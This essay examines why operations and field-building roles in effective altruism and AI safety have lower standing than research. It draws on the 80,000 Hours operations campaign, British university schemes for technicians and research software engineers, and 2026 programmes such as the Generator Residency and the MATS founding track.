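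Nanda thought that founding an organisation already brought fairly high status once it seemed to be going well, and he didn't want to promote it loudly to junior people. Kidd said junior people weren't his main audience. Kidd's experience suggests that potential founders may not need much more admiration. He did little more to encourage the MATS fellows who went on to found organisations than give a short talk in each programme and invite anyone interested to speak to him. He expects most of those founders were already interested.

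## What has been done to raise the standing of other work, and has it helped?

Kidd's short talks to MATS fellows were a modest effort compared with effective altruism's campaign for operations work in 2017 and 2018. Campaigners tried to convince the whole movement that operations was difficult, valuable and a sensible choice even for people who could do research. Some of the employers looking for staff worked on AI risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that closed in 2024.

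### The operations campaign

The Centre for Effective Altruism gave its 2017 conferences the theme "Doing Good Together". Kerry Vaughan, who worked there and complained that researchers got more respect than operations staff, said the Centre wanted members to think about what each of them did comparatively well. The Centre also held a retreat for people interested in operations and helped 80,000 Hours explain why operations work mattered.

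In the main article, *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (March 2018), Todd and Duda argued that operations jobs were among the highest-impact in the movement and that people misunderstood them. An edited version is still online as 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*. It draws on advice from 12 people who had done the work and on a 2017 survey in which leaders of effective altruism organisations named the skills most needed at their own organisation and in the movement as a whole.

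| Skill | Mentions for own organisation | Mentions for the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 |
| Management | 15 | 18 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 |
| Administrators, assistants and office managers | 10 | 6 |
| Machine learning and AI | 9 | 14 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 23 |

Leaders named researchers twice as often as operations staff when describing their own organisations' needs, but operations and administration together were named as often as research. The survey therefore supports the claim that operations was one of the biggest needs, but not that it was a bigger need than research.

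The leaders also estimated how much in donations they would have given up to keep a recent recruit for three years. The median was $1 million for a senior recruit and $250,000 for a junior one. These figures covered all kinds of work, so 80,000 Hours asked two managers about operations in particular. One, Kyle Scott, valued a good junior operations recruit at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. Both managers hired operations staff and had been promoting the work, so their answers are weak evidence that other leaders would have said the same.

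In the article, Malo Bourgon, who started in operations at MIRI and now runs it, said people saw operations work as easily replaceable and "a little bit second-tier". Caitlin Elizondo of the Centre for Effective Altruism thought people with a talent for operations often didn't know how rare it was, because schools compare pupils on academic skills and hardly ever on organising things. The article also gave examples of quick promotion. Carrick Flynn, for example, joined FHI as an office manager on a three-week contract and within about two years was assistant director of a centre for AI governance.

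But 80,000 Hours also warned that moving from operations into research doesn't normally work. A newcomer unsure which they prefer could reasonably conclude that they should try research first.

80,000 Hours argued that operations staff should probably earn more than equally skilled people in other jobs, because their work brought less recognition and their roles were hard to fill. But it had no power to make this happen. At university institutes such as FHI, the university set salaries, often too low to attract the best candidates.

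80,000 Hours followed with two podcast interviews in June and July 2018, and the guests disagreed about why operations matters. The second guest, Tanya Singh, was executive assistant to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran FHI. Extra donations couldn't buy more of his work because his salary was already covered, but she could free several hours of his week by taking over other tasks. Tara Mac Aulay, who had risen from head of operations to chief executive at the Centre for Effective Altruism, objected to seeing the job mainly as a way to save other people's time. She thought a good operations manager could enable an organisation to do work it couldn't do before.

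Their disagreement is relevant to prestige because people can admire an assistant for saving a famous philosopher's time and still rank philosophy first. Mac Aulay's argument gives operations a value that doesn't depend on whom it serves. The best example came from Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI, who thought an AI conference in Puerto Rico had probably been more important than any single piece of recent research.

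### Did the campaign work?

Interest in operations seems to have grown. A student who followed the campaign heard that the operations workshop at a London conference was so full that the organisers had to add a second room.

In a note added to the article in 2020, 80,000 Hours wrote that more people in the movement had become interested in operations, partly because of the article, and that employers also seemed to find it easier to hire from outside the movement. Several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, fewer jobs were open, and competition for them had increased.

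The note gives two reasons for the change, and only one involves persuading people to value operations. Todd and Duda had argued in their article that hiring outsiders usually didn't work, except for jobs such as accounting. If employers later became more willing to try it, they could have filled their vacancies even if nobody in the movement had come to value operations more.

By early 2022 some people thought the shortage of operations staff was back. Someone who worked in policy had talked to senior staff at three or more organisations, got the impression that it was worse than ever, and asked on an online forum whether this was wrong. A person who worked on hiring at Open Philanthropy replied that over the previous year people had asked them to recommend operations staff more often than any other kind, and that they could easily think of more than ten organisations that were struggling.

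A former operations employee at the Center for Human-Compatible AI rated the need for each kind of job from 0 (too many people) to 10 (an employer would pay a $20,000 signing bonus). Junior project managers scored 5, experienced project managers and chief operating officers 7, people managers 8, and chiefs of staff 9.

One recruiter, by contrast, had never noticed a shortage, even in 2018, and was surprised when 80,000 Hours made operations a priority. A job they advertised in about 2018 drew at least 50 applications worth reading, and by 2022 they regularly received more than 100. The number of highly skilled candidates in each round had risen from two or three to about ten.

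The recruiter's organisations were fully remote, while most of the employers who complained wanted people in San Francisco, Oxford or London. After reading the other replies, the recruiter accepted that there was probably more unmet demand than they had thought. They suggested that the shortage was really of founders and executives, and that calling these roles "operations" was confusing because most operations jobs are nothing like them.

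The recruiter's numbers are the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of the campaign. They suggest that the supply of applicants grew, but the earlier and later numbers are for different employers, and the movement also gained members and money in those years, which could explain the growth. The recruiter also didn't think there had been a shortage to begin with.

No comparable figure exists for prestige. The recruiter still described in-person operations jobs as low in status in 2022, and freedomandutility still counted ordinary operations among the undervalued jobs a year later. Respect for the work may have risen from an even lower level, but more applications wouldn't prove it. Someone who reads that operations jobs are hard to fill may apply because their chances look good, without respecting the work any more than before.

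I think the campaign brought in beginners and did much less for senior jobs, because that fits most of these accounts.

An article can persuade a student to apply within weeks, but the student will still lack the experience that comes from five years of running an organisation. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, reports that employers in two recent AI safety surveys had the most trouble filling senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff. The field is far larger than it was in 2018, so most of these vacancies are new, but they are for the same kinds of jobs as the vacancies then.

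### Technicians and software engineers in British universities

Universities have long had a similar problem with the staff who support research. Two British efforts to raise their standing went further than the operations campaign because they also changed employers' rules.

Many research projects depend on software, but the people who wrote it often held ordinary postdoctoral posts, and universities judged postdocs by their papers. Someone who spent two years building a simulation that ten other groups relied on could look unproductive. At a workshop in 2012, a group of these people proposed a name for their job, "research software engineer". Universities began to advertise posts with that title and set up central teams that worked for several departments. Unlike a three-year grant, a central team can offer a permanent job and the prospect of promotion. New journals also began publishing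 short papers about software, so that other researchers had something to cite.

The Technician Commitment, which began in 2017, is a pledge by universities and research institutes to their technical staff. It covers visibility, recognition, career development and the survival of technical skills. Signatories assess their own progress and draw up a plan. For example, a university might tell its departments to name technicians on papers they contributed to, or let a skilled technician earn promotion without becoming a manager.

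| Lever | Research software engineers | Technician Commitment | Operations campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | A new shared title | More visibility for existing jobs | No change |
| Promotion | Central teams with senior posts | Career development plans | Stories of people who rose quickly |
| Credit | Papers about software | Recognition for contributions to research | Articles and interviews |
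| Pay | Mainly through promotion | Mainly through promotion | A call for higher salaries |

More than 100 institutions have signed the Technician Commitment, and research software engineers now have their own professional society. This shows that employers adopted the titles and procedures, but not that professors respect technicians more. The universities that signed may also have been the ones that already treated technicians fairly well.

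AI safety organisations would find some of these measures hard to use. A university with thousands of staff can create a senior grade for technicians, but a non-profit with eight staff has nowhere to promote its only programme manager. Changing titles and giving credit would be easier. Software engineers gained from a precise name for their work, and AI safety organisations could likewise replace the vague "generalist" with names for particular jobs.

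### The new programmes

AI safety organisations' efforts in 2026 mostly concerned training, proof of skill and matching people to jobs. Few of these efforts were aimed directly at changing prestige.

| Effort | Main obstacles it addresses | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Generator Residency | Training, proof of skill, income while training | A three-month project with mentors and a stipend |
| MATS founding and field-building track | Training, prestige | Ten weeks with a mentor and the MATS name |
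| Astra's field-building places | Training, matching | Full-time work with a senior adviser |
| ML4Good's non-technical courses | Knowledge of the field | Introductory training |
| Lateral Workshop | Knowledge of the field, matching | Three days for experienced professionals |
| Talent Commons | Proof of skill, matching | A shared directory of applicants |
| 80,000 Hours' career advice | Prestige, matching | Articles, a job board and individual calls |

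Kairos and Constellation planned the Generator Residency for 15 to 30 people and took 27, who worked in Berkeley from mid-June to the end of August. Residents received housing, travel and $6,000 a month, $1,000 more than the monthly living stipend MATS pays its fellows. Someone choosing between the two programmes therefore had no financial reason to prefer research.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the residents' projects. Matt Handzel was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of his time on recruitment, writing job descriptions and contacting candidates. Eliana Du did the same job for a team leader at Constellation, where her work ranged from answering emails to helping search for a chief executive. Both can now offer a reference from a senior person who has seen them do the job, something employers say they can't get from a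 CV.

Joe Hajj worked on a different part of the shortage. He interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, found that new managers typically get no training, and began testing a series of workshops for them. If the workshops are effective, they could help organisations that can't find experienced managers develop better managers from their own staff.

A few projects were close to research. Matthew Kenney built tools for interviewing AI models about their welfare and ran experiments on whether models can accurately report what they have learned to do. This work is useful, but it doesn't seem to fill a gap that researchers leave.

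Most of the other projects recruit, train or place more people. One resident organised a weekend to interest 40 leading competitive debaters in AI safety. Two were planning an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical people who might move into policy, and another was looking into placing full-time organisers with university groups. These projects could have large effects later, but an event like the debaters' weekend does little in the short run for an institute that needs a head of operations.

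Kairos and Constellation have not published how many people applied or how many residents have found jobs. They hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within 12 months of the programme ending, which can't be fairly tested until late August 2027.

Even then, a high placement rate could mean only that the residency chose good people who would have found jobs anyway. Comparing residents with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. If 12 of 20 residents and 10 of 20 of those applicants found jobs in the field, the residency would have made a difference to about two people, even though 60% of its residents found jobs.

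In a quick review, Kairos found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in one of its programmes. This figure covers all of its programmes and should not be credited to Generator, because Kairos also runs SPAR, which trains researchers and expects to accept more than 500 people in its current round.

Kairos's growth may help generalists as much as its training does. It had three staff in January 2026. It has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and has been hiring for ten jobs in events, support for university groups, incubation and special projects. The money pays for the kind of jobs that generalists need after a residency.

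### Founders in a research fellowship

The founding and field-building track at MATS began on 28 September 2026 and ends on 4 December, so it has no graduates yet. No applicant numbers have been published either. For prestige, it is the most interesting of the new efforts because it lets future founders put MATS on their CVs, as future researchers do.

MATS still describes the programme as a research fellowship. Fellows normally submit a research plan halfway through and present their research at the end. Those who show "strong research potential" can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received it. MATS may not have rewritten this description for the new track. But if it applied the same test to founders, someone with an excellent plan for an organisation could lose out to someone with a better paper.

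Astra's description has the same problem. Constellation lists field-building as one of the fellowship's four areas, yet says the programme is for "emerging researchers". Somebody who wants to run conferences might read that and not apply.

The same few people also influence several of these programmes. Sean Ahrens, a Generator resident, advised MATS on how to review applications to its new track and did similar work for Astra, which has begun to accept founders. This spreads useful knowledge quickly. But if these advisers share a mistaken idea of what makes a good founder, the programmes they advise will all misjudge the same applicants.

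### People who can't spend a summer in Berkeley

Residential programmes suit people in their twenties better than those with children, a mortgage or a job they can't leave. Ochotnicka, who has managed programmes and events and taken four BlueDot courses, called Generator a fantastic first step but wanted something for people with decades of experience who can't move to California for several weeks. Another reader, with a communications background, was often the oldest person at AI safety events and the only one without research or technical training. She felt an implicit hierarchy in which research was "the real work".

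Two Generator residents designed the Lateral Workshop for people in this position. The fully funded event was planned for 11 to 13 September, with talks, individual conversations and information about grants for changing careers. Three days is much easier to arrange than three months, but it gives participants little time to show an employer what they can do.

Early-career generalists who had struggled to enter the field set up Gen Stream in London. They point out that Generator runs only once a year and only in the United States. Gen Stream is at an early stage, and they warn applicants that a cohort may not run if too few people are interested.

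The organisers of *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a 2026 panel discussion, pointed out that most people still get into the field through contacts. One panellist, Joping Chai, nevertheless came from outside the field, joining Apollo Research as its people and operations manager after jobs in consulting, online retail and Singapore's public service.

Talent Commons is meant to make contacts matter less in hiring. Bryan Sukidi, another Generator resident, built it as a directory in which organisations share information about their applicants, with the applicants' consent. A recruiter could use it to find someone who had done well in another organisation's hiring round. MATS, Constellation and Kairos are involved in an early trial.

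The directory could also repeat existing biases. Most fellowships train researchers, so most of the information they can share is about research ability. And if one organisation gives an applicant a poor assessment, every other employer might see it, whereas previously the applicant could have started afresh.

### The new career advice

80,000 Hours now recommends field-building as strongly as it once recommended operations. It thinks many people in research and policy jobs should move into field-building, and cites the hiring experience of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. One round of the institute's policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but only a few qualified people responded when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship.

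The contrast is striking because the employer and the subject were the same, but it compares everyone who applied for the fellowship with only the qualified applicants for the job. The institute may have received hundreds of applications for the job too, and many of the thousands who applied for the fellowship may have been unsuitable.

The advice covers the drawbacks of field-building. Field-builders are less likely to speak at conferences or appear on podcasts, and they may get less training from experienced colleagues. It is also easier to move from research or policy into field-building than the other way round. These drawbacks give a careful newcomer another reason to start in research.

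Employers often reject senior professionals for knowing too little about AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, recruiters want evidence of good strategic decisions in the field, but people outside it have few chances to make any. 80,000 Hours offers these professionals individual calls because it thinks busy people need to learn about the field in hours rather than weeks.

Its approach to pay has changed since the operations campaign. Its advisers sometimes suggest that experienced people think of the move as an "impact sabbatical", accepting a lower salary for a few years before returning to the private sector. The two positions are compatible, because the 2018 campaign compared pay with other jobs in the movement, while the sabbatical advice compares it with pay at private companies. But asking candidates to accept less, rather than asking employers to pay more, works only for people who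 can afford the lower salary.

One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer people were interested. If that is typical, career advice could help. There are no figures yet on how many people have changed their plans because of the 2026 articles.

### When advice outlasts the shortage

Career advice stays online long after conditions change. 80,000 Hours' article no longer includes the 2020 note that operations jobs had become more competitive. In a newer note, 80,000 Hours says that organisations need more operations staff because funding grew in 2021 and 2022. That note is still there, even though FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of the movement's main donors, collapsed in November 2022. In 2026 80,000 Hours recommended the article to junior candidates as a good place to start. Demand has grown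 again since the collapse, so the conclusion may be right, but a reader can't tell that from a 2017 survey.

Even advice that is correct when it appears can attract too many people, because training takes years. Suppose employers need 50 new operations managers a year and only 30 people qualify. An adviser announces the shortage, and each year 60 extra people start three years of training, unaware of the others. The shortage doesn't ease until the first 60 qualify. The adviser withdraws the advice that day, but another 120 people are still in training. Over the next three years 270 people qualify, including the usual 30 a year. There are 150 new jobs and at most 60 old vacancies, so at least 60 of them can't get the jobs they trained for.

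The student who heard about the crowded workshop in London worried about this and asked 80,000 Hours to publish how many people were pursuing each career. A staff member replied that the people it advised weren't representative, and that a useful count would have to include people outside the movement, allow for applicants' commitment, seniority and chances of success, and estimate when each of them would be ready. The staff member thought poor data could mislead people and that producing a good count would be a big project.

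A second glut is most likely among beginners. Generator has 27 residents, which Kairos and Constellation estimate is several times the number of generalists that the older field-building programmes placed in jobs each year. If employers keep looking mainly for heads of operations with years of experience, some of these residents will struggle to find work while the senior jobs stay empty. Kairos's expansion and the new money from funders make this less likely, as long as the money continues.

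The new programmes could also become prestigious without raising the standing of the work itself. MATS is already an example, if one participant was right that its fellows have more prestige than its staff. A residency that rejects most of its applicants looks impressive, and an ambitious graduate might do it for the credential and then take a research job. Applications to the founding track will therefore be weak evidence of how people regard founders. Applications for ordinary staff jobs at MATS or Kairos would be better evidence, as would the number of former residents still managing people, running events or raising money two years later.
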